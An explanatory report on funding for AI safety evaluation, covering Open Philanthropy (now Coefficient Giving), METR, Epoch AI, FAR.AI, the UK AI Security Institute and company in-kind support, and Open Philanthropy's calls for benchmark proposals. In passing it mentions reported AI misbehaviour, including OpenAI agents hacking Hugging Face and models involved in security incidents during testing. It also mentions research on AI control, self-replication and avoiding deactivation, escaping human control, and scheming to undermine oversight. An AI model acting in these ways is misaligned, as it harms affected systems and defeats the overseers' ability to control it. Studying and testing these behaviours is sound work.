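# Who pays for AI safety evaluation, and how the money shapes it: Open Philanthropy, AI companies and other funders

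## What is AI safety evaluation, and why does someone have to pay for it?

AI safety evaluation measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, so that people can judge whether those systems are dangerous. An evaluation consists of the tasks, the conditions under which a system attempts them, the scoring, and the report. A benchmark is only a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems.

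The companies that build AI models evaluate them before release. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, also test the models or check the developer's own risk assessments. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* One philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), has paid for much of the work outside the companies. The companies provide access to their models, free usage and some direct payment.

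### What an evaluation involves

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can repair software. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses real bug reports from open-source projects. The evaluator gives the model access to files and a terminal, which makes it an AI agent, meaning a language model that can use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of the faulty code. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making such tests cheaper, describes how the agent then reads files, runs commands and changes its approach when something fails. When the agent stops, a program tests the edited code, and the agent gets credit only if the code passes. Its score is the share of bugs it fixed.

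This is a capability evaluation, a test of what a system can do when it tries. Fixing a bug is harmless, but tasks further along the same scale matter for safety. METR's scale runs from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently, METR has begun to study what agents tend to do, including whether they might act in ways no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. That requires different tests, because an agent that can break into a computer may never do so unprompted.

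### Where the money goes

Before anyone can test a model, someone has to write the tasks. In December 2023 METR offered a public bounty for task ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested implementations, which suggests how much work it takes to turn an idea into a usable test. Tasks also become too easy as models improve. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks behind the original version took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR has to build new ones.

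Those human times cost money too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, drew on timed attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, had their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. The researchers kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460, after removing failures, attempts with problems such as forbidden AI help, and attempts at tasks outside the study. Each attempt at an eight-hour task takes up a professional's working day, whether or not the result is usable. When nobody had succeeded at a task, the researchers estimated its length by hand, which is cheaper and presumably less reliable.

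Running the model also costs money. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and an agent uses many tokens on a long task. *EarlyEval* puts a single pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars for a leading model, and counts that benchmark among the less expensive per task. One pass is rarely enough. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work, has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, or 445 attempts per agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) adds that the cost of a run depends on the benchmark, the model and the scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), so the price of one combination is a poor guide to the price of another. Some tests also need computing power beyond what the model uses. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark on which agents attempt real AI research, can cost over $300 in model usage,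 plus an estimated $360 for the graphics processor that runs the agent's experiments.

Professional evaluators work at a different scale. In March 2026 an attacker stole one of METR's access keys for publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free (METR, 2026). METR's staff missed the theft partly because heavy usage and odd error messages were normal for them, and partly because the free credits had no spending limit. The $600,000 is the value of the stolen usage, not the price of an evaluation, but it shows how much free usage a company can give an evaluator.

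Security is a large expense. METR has access to unreleased models and to confidential information about how companies train them, and few companies would share either with an organisation that could not protect it. After the theft, and after attackers probed its servers in May 2026, METR hired a security lead, planned to add a full-time security engineer and bought more help from an outside consultancy.

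Qualified staff may be the scarcest resource. An evaluator needs people who understand the most advanced models well enough to find flaws in a developer's safety argument, and AI companies recruit the same people at salaries that a nonprofit struggles to match. More funding helps only up to a point. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but Business Standard reported in September that Barnes had told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers.

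### Why the work needs a funder

An evaluator that publishes its findings has no obvious customer. The public benefits from a warning about a dangerous model but does not buy it, and the developer could afford to buy it but may not want it. Coefficient Giving (2025), announcing its new name, made a similar argument about AI safety in general. It argued that competition leads to too little investment in safety because the rewards for more capable AI come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people.

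That argument comes from a funder, and it omits that companies do pay for some outside evaluation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains why in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. So a company can have good reasons to pay for scrutiny, but it has much weaker reasons to pay for scrutiny that it does not choose and cannot end. Philanthropic funders and governments might pay for that kind.

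### Who pays, and what control comes with the payment

Philanthropic funders, AI companies and governments all support evaluation, and a single evaluator may depend on all of them. METR, for example, gets most of its funding from donations by foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees advanced AI models. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from them.

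A funder's influence depends a good deal on the form of its support. A general grant pays for an organisation's work as a whole and lets the recipient decide how to spend it. The funder exercises its power when it chooses the organisation and when it decides whether to renew the grant.

A project grant funds a defined piece of work. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the nonprofit TED, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for a joint effort named Project Canary. RAND (2024) said the project aimed to develop tools for finding risks in AI systems and to evaluate each new generation of leading models before release. A grant like this sets the subject of the work in advance, but it does not normally give the donor any say over the scores models receive.

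Contracts give a funder more control, because a buyer can usually specify what it will receive and set terms on confidentiality and publication. It therefore matters a lot who the buyer is. The European AI Office buys METR's advice on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and none of the Office's own models are being tested, since it has none. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate Anthropic itself. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said pooled or government funding would be better.

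In-kind support means free model usage, access to unreleased systems, computing time or office space. It is easy to underrate because it involves no payment. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only one company can grant access to a given unreleased model. The company can also attach conditions. Under the arrangements Anthropic was developing in October 2026, evaluators with the most limited access need the company's approval before they publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

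### Open Philanthropy and its donors

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which researches charities and advises donors on which ones do the most good. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and asked GiveWell how to spend its money. Together they started GiveWell Labs to look for promising causes of any kind, anywhere in the world. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, and separated from GiveWell in June 2017. GiveWell (2017) notes, however, that each organisation still has a senior figure from the other on its board.

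The money stayed with the couple. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Good Ventures had no full-time employees of its own shortly before the renaming. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, across all causes from malaria to farm animals, and only about $4 million in other areas that interested it. Other donors have since become more important, a shift the new name was meant to signal. They provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the renaming.

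Tuna says she funds AI safety because competition pushes the technology forward faster than institutions can adapt. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she compares AI to nuclear power. She says early accidents led to regulation that stalled the American nuclear industry for decades, and that more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented those accidents. The organisation chooses causes by how important and tractable they are, and by how little money they already attract from others. A funder that seeks out neglected fields will often become their main funder, and researchers there will have few other sources of funding.

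Most grants begin when a staff member spots a possible recipient, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The organisation occasionally holds open calls for proposals, as it did for AI evaluation in 2023 and 2025. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Senior staff then decide whether to back the grant, and the proposal sometimes changes substantially at this stage, for example because they want a narrower focus. Formally, the organisation only recommends the grant to whichever body holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, but over 99.5% of the grants that staff have conditionally approved have gone through, so staff effectively make the decision. However, the donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, sit on the boards of both entities that employ most of the staff, and Tuna chairs both boards, according to Coefficient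 Giving's *Our Structure*.

The funder supervises grants lightly after paying them out, so it has most of its influence before the research starts. By default, recipients don't have to write formal reports. Staff check in on most grants, commonly every six months, and investigate again if the recipient seeks a renewal.

### Influence on questions and influence on results

Money could change which questions researchers study or what they report finding. METR says independent funding has been crucial to its ability to pursue the most promising research directions, and is part of how it keeps its research accurate. These are METR's own statements about its funding, not tests of whether the funding had those effects.

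Either of these effects can easily occur without the other. Suppose a foundation pays ten groups to measure whether models can hack into computers, and pays nobody to measure whether models give dangerous medical advice. Even if all ten groups report their findings honestly, the public will learn a lot about hacking but still know very little about the medical risk. A company could also let an evaluator ask whatever it likes and then delete an embarrassing answer, which would make the report wrong.

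Influence on the research agenda and influence on results also require different evidence. Showing that a funder shifted the agenda requires an estimate of what the researchers would have studied without the grant. Evidence that a payer distorted the results could come from comparing reports on the same system by evaluators with different payers, or from comparing a draft with the published version. A finding that one funder dominates a field is therefore relevant to the agenda, but it doesn't show whether anyone's scores are honest.

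Reuters reported in October 2026, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. A company with a good motive for cutting a passage may still remove evidence that a conclusion needs. In a milder case, METR showed its account of the stolen credits to several of the AI companies it works with before publication, and made what it described as minor wording changes in response. It disclosed this at the foot of the post but didn't list the changes.

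## How much money goes into AI safety evaluation, and who provides it?

Nobody publishes a total for AI safety evaluation. The closest figures cover private funding for AI safety as a whole, which includes testing but also research on training safer models, policy work, fellowships and conferences. The table gives rounded amounts for the main funders. Most are estimates based on public grant lists, announcements and job adverts.

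| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | The funder's own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Growth in its published total from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess from its grants so far and its plans for all causes |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | A job advert |
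| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Midpoint of a planned $20M to $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | A guess, since it has not published the size of an earlier 2026 call |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | A rough figure for a new fund |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | A plan to multiply its first $400,000 of grants by ten |

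Longview advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it directs comes from donors acting on its recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, borrows that fund's method of choosing grants. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Manifund runs a platform on which every grant is public, and BlueDot Impact mainly trains people to work in AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Of two smaller funds, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives perhaps $10 million a year and the Long-Term Future Fund perhaps $3 million.

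These funders pay for quite different kinds of work. Coefficient's 226 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's 234 averaged about $26,000. A grant of Manifund's size can pay for a researcher to run an existing benchmark many times, but it can't keep an organisation like METR going, and few of the funders in the table could do that alone.

### How reliable the figures are

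The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of the grants it lists publicly under two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. This sum excludes any AI grants that Coefficient keeps private, and it may include a few that have little to do with AI. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient has since reported $351 million for 2025, up from $168 million in 2024, and forecast over $1 billion for 2026. Those figures cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). They probably leave out AI policy, which would explain some of the gap between $351 million and $400 million.

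Coefficient Giving's total giving across all causes rose by over 50 percent in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, while its AI safety giving more than doubled.

Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Several of its largest recent grants run for two or three years, so recipients will spend a good part of the 2026 total in 2027 or later.

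The estimate for Longview is weaker. Its published total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and doubling that $177 million increase gives about $350 million for the year. This assumes that the second half of the year resembles the first, which a couple of very large gifts could easily have inflated. The $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety funding is weaker still. The foundation had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes, so the estimate is a guess between those two numbers. Macroscopic also supports animal welfare, so its $100 million may include money for other causes.

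Some of the money appears in the table twice. When Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants, the same dollars can appear in both rows. Lightcone Commons got its first money from Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, all of whom also give through other channels. The double-counted sums are probably too small to change the overall picture.

If the table's estimates are right, the total is about $540 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from about three-quarters to a little over half, which would make the field less dependent on one funder. Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for most of that change. If they gave nothing beyond what they had reported when the estimates were made, Coefficient would still provide about two-thirds of the 2026 total.

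Coefficient also has about 70 staff working on AI safety, nearly twice as many as all the other funders in the table together. It says staff time is still the main limit on its giving, and it has sped up its decisions. Although its grants have become much larger, a typical one now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

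The funder is in a hurry partly because it thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new philanthropic money, which organisations will use better if they have already had time to hire and plan. It has therefore encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more, including bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. Both are major costs for evaluators, so some of the growth in funding will go into paying the same staff more.

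### What evaluators receive

METR describes its 2024 award from the Audacious Project as its first funding on an institutional scale. Project Canary received roughly $38 million, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). That leaves about $21 million for RAND. RAND's evaluations mainly concern misuse, while METR's concern what AI systems can do on their own. RAND's *Canary* mentions further support for related work from RAND's discretionary funds, so RAND spends more in this area than the award suggests. METR didn't say how many years its $17 million had to last, so it is hard to estimate an annual budget from the award.

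METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main areas of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, METR had raised $71 million in commitments, almost five times the combined total of about $15 million. According to METR's *Updates*, the money will pay for measuring autonomous capabilities, tracking whether AI is speeding up its own development, testing the systems that monitor AI agents and investigating incidents.

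Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported that METR had around 35 staff and that its highest advertised salary was $503,000. If METR paid all 35 people that much, salaries would cost about $18 million a year, and the new commitments would cover them for four years. This estimate leaves out computing, contractors and other costs, but it fits Barnes's remark that METR is short of talent rather than money.

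METR, the best-known evaluator, names many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Longview's pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, is not on the list and doesn't appear to be a major direct donor. METR says it has many other supporters and doesn't disclose how much each one gave, so the list doesn't show where most of its money comes from.

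FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, studies how AI systems fail under attack, among other things. It secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters:

- Coefficient Giving
- Schmidt Sciences
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank
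- the AI Safety Fund, which has the support of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies

FAR.AI presents this variety of funders as a source of independence. Without the individual amounts, outsiders can't tell whether the five gave similar sums or one gave nearly everything. Much of the money will go to work other than evaluation. FAR.AI planned to double its research staff from 15 to more than 30, start an AI governance team, support over 20 fellows a year and add a third annual workshop.

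Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million (about $80 million at the October 2026 exchange rate) for each of the next four years. The department said this was enough to maintain current operations, but warned that actual spending could differ.

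That plan is out of date because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the amount as $161 million and links the package to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the money was part of the Autumn Budget. If the government spread the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

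Even before the increase, the British government was probably one of the largest funders of evaluation specifically. It spends far less on the institute than Coefficient gives to AI safety, but testing models is one of the institute's main jobs, while Coefficient divides its money among many kinds of work.

### How much Epoch AI depends on one funder

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI and builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Unlike METR and FAR.AI, it publishes how much most of its larger donors gave. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those with stated amounts add up as follows.

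| Donor | Total of listed donations |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 |
| Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,246,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 |
| All donors | $50,056,707 |

Coefficient's nine grants, made between June 2022 and October 2026, account for 95.6 percent of the total. The latest grant, of $22.7 million, is by far the biggest, but Coefficient's share is still 93 percent if all donations from October 2026 are excluded.

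That latest grant is almost exactly a third of the $68 million, three-year renewal Coefficient Giving announced for Epoch, so it is probably the first of three annual payments. If so, Epoch now receives about $23 million a year from one source and is using it to roughly triple its capacity. Its other listed donors have given a total of $2.2 million since March 2023. If Coefficient did not renew the grant in 2029, Epoch would have to find a new donor much larger than these or become much smaller.

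The 96 percent covers only listed donations, and Epoch has other income. The list omits gifts under $70,000 and gives no amount for a Schmidt Sciences grant for a pilot of new FrontierMath problems. Most importantly, it leaves out paid contracts. Epoch separately names its larger clients and partners, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the EU AI Office and several investment firms, but gives no prices. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so the contracts could bring in substantial income.

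Another $10 million of income from other sources would lower Coefficient's share to about 80 percent. Epoch AI says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. If "most" meant only slightly more than half, and the unlisted gifts were small, Coefficient would still provide nearly half of Epoch's income. The true share is probably well above that, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

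Only three of Coefficient's nine grants to Epoch had a specific purpose. They provided $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath. The other $44.4 million, about 93 percent of Coefficient's support, was for Epoch's general operations, so Epoch makes most decisions about individual projects itself.

### Why there is no reliable total for evaluation

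Those unrestricted grants are one reason nobody can add up the money for evaluation. Epoch uses its general funding for benchmarks, data on AI companies, and research on the economics of AI. An outsider would need its internal accounts to see how much goes to each. Only a little of the money in the field is clearly labeled as being for evaluation, such as the $25 million for Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks.

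It is also unclear what counts as evaluation. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm (known as AI control). Redwood's chief scientist also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That investigation arguably counts as evaluation because it was a close study of how AI systems behaved, but much of Redwood's other work is about preventing harm. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution, is for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Including or excluding grants like these could change the total by more than METR's whole budget.

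Some costs don't appear as grants. AI companies generally don't publish what they spend on testing their own models. They also give evaluators free usage, which costs them less to provide than its list price.

Funding for the four organisations above adds up to roughly $155 million to $205 million a year. The AI Security Institute's budget is about $80 million a year, Epoch gets about $23 million a year from Coefficient, and FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025. METR's commitments would add $24 million a year if they lasted three years, or $71 million if METR spent them in one. The total includes money for FAR.AI's workshops and Epoch's data-centre tracking, which aren't evaluation, and counts the institute's support for METR twice. It also leaves out RAND, university researchers, smaller evaluators and the companies' own testing, and there is no good way to tell whether these omissions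 outweigh the overcounting.

### How this compares with company spending

Whatever the exact figure, it is far smaller than what companies invest in building AI. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and other partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres for AI over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, about 70 times the 2026 total for all the AI safety funders in the first table. The $500 billion is planned rather than spent, and OpenAI was to supply only part of it, but the comparison also leaves out every other project to build AI.

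Companies can match a government evaluator's budget without spending much cash. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. At face value, that is more than three times what the AI Security Institute was due to spend in 2026/27.

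## What did Open Philanthropy ask applicants to build?

Open Philanthropy ran two public calls for funding applications, known as requests for proposals, for work on measuring AI capabilities. In November 2023, it asked for benchmarks that measure how well AI agents do important real-world work. In February 2025, it asked for harder tests of particular dangerous abilities, better evaluation methods, and secure ways for outsiders to test models. A smaller companion call in 2023 covered other research on the effects of language models.

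| Call | Opened | Closed | Expected size of a grant | Total given in the closing notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for AI agents | November 2023 | July 2024 | $0.3M to $3M | $25M |
| Real-world impacts of language models | November 2023 | May 2024 | $0.3M to $3M | $2M |
| Improving capability evaluations | February 2025 | April 2025 | $0.2M to $5M | None |

### Why the funder wanted new benchmarks

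After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, experts disagreed sharply about what would follow. Some expected agents built on language models to outperform professionals at nearly every task within five to twenty years. Others, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the technology would run into fundamental limits. Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's funding of research to clarify the risks from AI, announced both calls in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023) as a way to build scientific understanding of how far the technology would go.

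Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle the dispute. Most tested how accurately a chatbot answered self-contained questions. Some put agents in video games or text adventures, whose relevance to real work is debatable. Others had agents find simple facts on websites, and even a perfect score would be little evidence that an agent could do a professional's job.

A 2022 forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, illustrates the problem. Open Philanthropy reported that the most worried third of participants gave a median 7.5 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01 percent. Yet both groups expected almost the same scores by 2030 on two standard benchmarks, about 87 percent on MATH (competition problems) and 89 percent on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), so neither group would have a reason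 to change its mind if models reached those scores.

A follow-up project found that the two groups did disagree about whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that a model could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. The worried group's median forecast was 28.3 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. The sceptics would become more concerned if evaluators reached that conclusion. A test like this can help resolve a disagreement because the two sides expect different results. One question is weak evidence, though, and the funder itself called it preliminary.

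Open Philanthropy thought the right policy depended heavily on whether AI agents were about to outperform people at everything. If they were, governments might need controls as strict as those on nuclear weapons, possibly including a worldwide ban on developing the most advanced models. If the sceptics were right, those controls would be a harmful overreaction.

### The three criteria, and a dinner for four

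Open Philanthropy set three main criteria, which it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

Construct validity is how well a test score reflects what the test is meant to measure, in this case the effect agents would soon have on the world. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred tasks that come up in real professions. Applicants could propose a benchmark based on a game, but they had to make a stronger case for it, because sceptics and enthusiasts would draw very different conclusions from an agent's skill at chess.

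A task is consequential if it would matter a lot that an agent could do it. Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks in a benchmark to take a typical expert in a fairly common, well-paid profession at least a few hours. As an extreme example, it cited DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars.

A continuous scale means that scores rise gradually as models improve, which gives people some warning. Scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from below 10 percent to above 50 percent, and Open Philanthropy said it didn't know how to prevent such jumps. It suggested including tasks at many levels of difficulty, giving partial credit, and counting how often a person had to help.

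Open Philanthropy gave a sample task that illustrates these criteria. An agent has to prepare a nice meal for four people, one of them vegetarian, within two hours and on a fixed budget. It can't cook, so it orders ingredients online, hires a cook through a site such as TaskRabbit, and tells the cook what to do and in what order. Open Philanthropy offered this only as an example of a test that involves people.

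The task has fairly good construct validity, because caterers and household managers do this sort of work and the agent would deal with real shops and a real worker. But a good cook could make a good meal from bad instructions, so a high score might partly reflect the cook's ability. The designers could reduce this problem by telling the cook to follow the instructions literally.

The dinner task does worse on consequence, because few people would change their minds about AI if an agent organised one dinner, and two hours is short compared with the hardest tasks the funder wanted. It would work better as an intermediate task, with something like catering a wedding for 200 people above it. It would be easy to score on a continuous scale, since the agent could earn points for choosing a suitable menu, having groceries arrive on time, staying within budget and serving the food before the deadline.

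The dinner would also be an awkward test to run, because every attempt requires paying for groceries and wages, people have to judge whether the meal is nice, and no two attempts go the same way. Open Philanthropy was willing to support tasks that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run, grading by human judges, and results that vary between attempts. It would also accept benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks, compared with 812 in WebArena, an existing test of agents on websites.

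By choosing realism over a larger number of tasks, the funder accepted less precise scores. If an agent succeeds at a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an agent that succeeds half the time, that is about 11 percentage points with 20 tasks but less than 2 points with 812. It would therefore be hard to distinguish an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent from one with 60 percent using a 20-task benchmark. Partial credit reduces the problem because it provides more information about each attempt than a pass or fail.

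### What applicants could not build

A project had to produce a set of tasks for agents and the results of running at least one agent on them. Open Philanthropy ruled out the following kinds of project:

- better designs for agents, tested on existing benchmarks
- question-and-answer tests for a model without tools
- tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including when users try to trick them
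- tests of models' alignment, values, ethics or fairness
- beneficial applications, such as tools to help doctors or to translate less widely used languages
- broader studies of real-world effects, such as randomised trials and expert surveys, which the companion call covered

Suppose a research group builds a simulated bank with accounts, staff email and a customer help desk. It could use the simulation to test whether an agent can empty a customer's account when told to, whether the agent refuses, whether it treats customers with foreign names worse, or whether it helps elderly customers avoid fraud. All four studies would require much the same software and skills, but only the first was eligible for funding.

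A list like this shapes research before the funder judges any proposals. Researchers who want the money will propose the theft study, so the funder never has to reject the fairness study. Counting rejected applications would therefore understate the funder's influence. Open Philanthropy also named METR's tasks and the tests in Anthropic's safety policy as examples of eligible work, and pointed applicants to METR's software and its standard format for tasks. That gave newcomers a practical reason to copy an established evaluator's methods as well as its subject.

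Open Philanthropy had reasonable grounds for these limits. According to the slides from a webinar for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe depend on agents that pursue goals autonomously, and evaluators had especially neglected this ability. Tests of refusal, ethics and social bias already existed. It is also useful to know what an agent could do if its safeguards failed, because a company can change how often a model refuses without changing what the model can do.

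A capability test can't show what agents tend to do or whom they treat badly. Open Philanthropy's exclusions left those questions to other funders or to its other programmes, though the list of exclusions alone doesn't show that any researcher changed plans because of it.

The terms made the offer attractive to small groups. Open Philanthropy expected teams of one to ten people and would pay for staff, contractors, office space, model usage and other computing. Universities could take no more than 10 percent for overheads. Anthropic agreed to give grantees free access to its latest released model, and OpenAI agreed to consider raising their usage limits.

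The call closed on 26 July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. If every grant fell within the expected range, there were between 9 and 83. One of them, Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*, provided about $1.05 million to test whether agents can speed up AI research. Open Philanthropy had considered the objection that better benchmarks might help companies build dangerous AI sooner, but decided the benefits were greater.

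### The companion call on real-world impacts

Open Philanthropy opened its second 2023 call for proposals, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, to gather evidence on what language models were doing outside the test conditions of benchmarks. It suggested randomised trials, opinion polls, interviews with people who deploy agents, collections of real cases, economic statistics and expert forecasts.

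Open Philanthropy cited two earlier studies as models. In a GitHub trial, programmers who used the company's coding assistant took about one hour to write a simple web server, while those without it took about two. Researchers at Harvard Business School found that consultants using GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than colleagues without it, but did some other tasks worse. Both results would be hard to predict from a benchmark score because they depend on how people use the tool.

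Open Philanthropy was especially interested in conditional forecasts, which estimate the real-world effects of models reaching a given score. For example, an expert might estimate how many programming jobs would disappear within two years of an agent scoring 80 percent on a software benchmark. Without such an estimate, people can agree on a score and still disagree about whether to worry.

The companion call closed on 3 May 2024 after $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. The benchmark call paid out more than twelve times as much. Open Philanthropy had encouraged people whose projects suited the benchmark call to apply there, and had warned that it was more likely to reject proposals for the companion call because they would vary more in how well they served its priorities. So the gap partly reflects a preference it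 had stated in advance. The quality and number of applications may also have mattered, but the closing notices don't report either.

### Why the 2025 call focused on company commitments

By February 2025 Open Philanthropy had a more specific use for evaluations in mind. Its *Request for Proposals* focused on "if-then commitments", in which an AI company promises to take a certain step if its models show a certain capability. For example, a company might promise to improve its security or pause training once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. Sixteen companies had signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

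Commitments like these appeal both to people who expect dangerous AI soon, because they get a promise of action, and to sceptics, who give up little by agreeing because they don't expect the condition to be met for a long time. But the commitments depend on an accurate test. If the test misses a dangerous capability, the company carries on as before, and if it raises a false alarm, the company pays for precautions it didn't need. Open Philanthropy worried that existing evaluations weren't good enough to support such decisions.

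When Open Philanthropy announced the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the companies' safety policies were "safety-washing" and that tests like Cybench, which measures hacking skills, or RE-Bench, which measures AI research skills, couldn't inform decisions. A staff member replied that companies weren't the main audience for the results, and that voluntary policies shouldn't govern model releases in the long run. The staff member defended the two tests as useful but imperfect evidence, and agreed that evaluations would have to become harder and more robust before people could rely on them.

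That is a fair defence of measuring capabilities, but it makes the argument from company commitments less important. A company can weaken a voluntary commitment when a test becomes inconvenient, and a better test won't prevent that. The call for proposals is easier to justify if governments also use the results.

### What changed in the benchmarks

The 2023 call had covered any consequential work, including ordinary jobs. In 2025 Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks directly relevant to global catastrophe, meaning harm on an enormous scale, such as a threat to billions of lives. It named four areas:

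- AI research, because systems that can do it might speed up AI development faster than society can adapt
- quickly mastering unfamiliar competitive environments, an ability that could help an AI system escape human control
- undermining human oversight, for example through scheming, persuasion, or a model's awareness of its own situation
- cyberattacks, ideally from the first step to the last, with scores that show which kinds of real attacker a model can match

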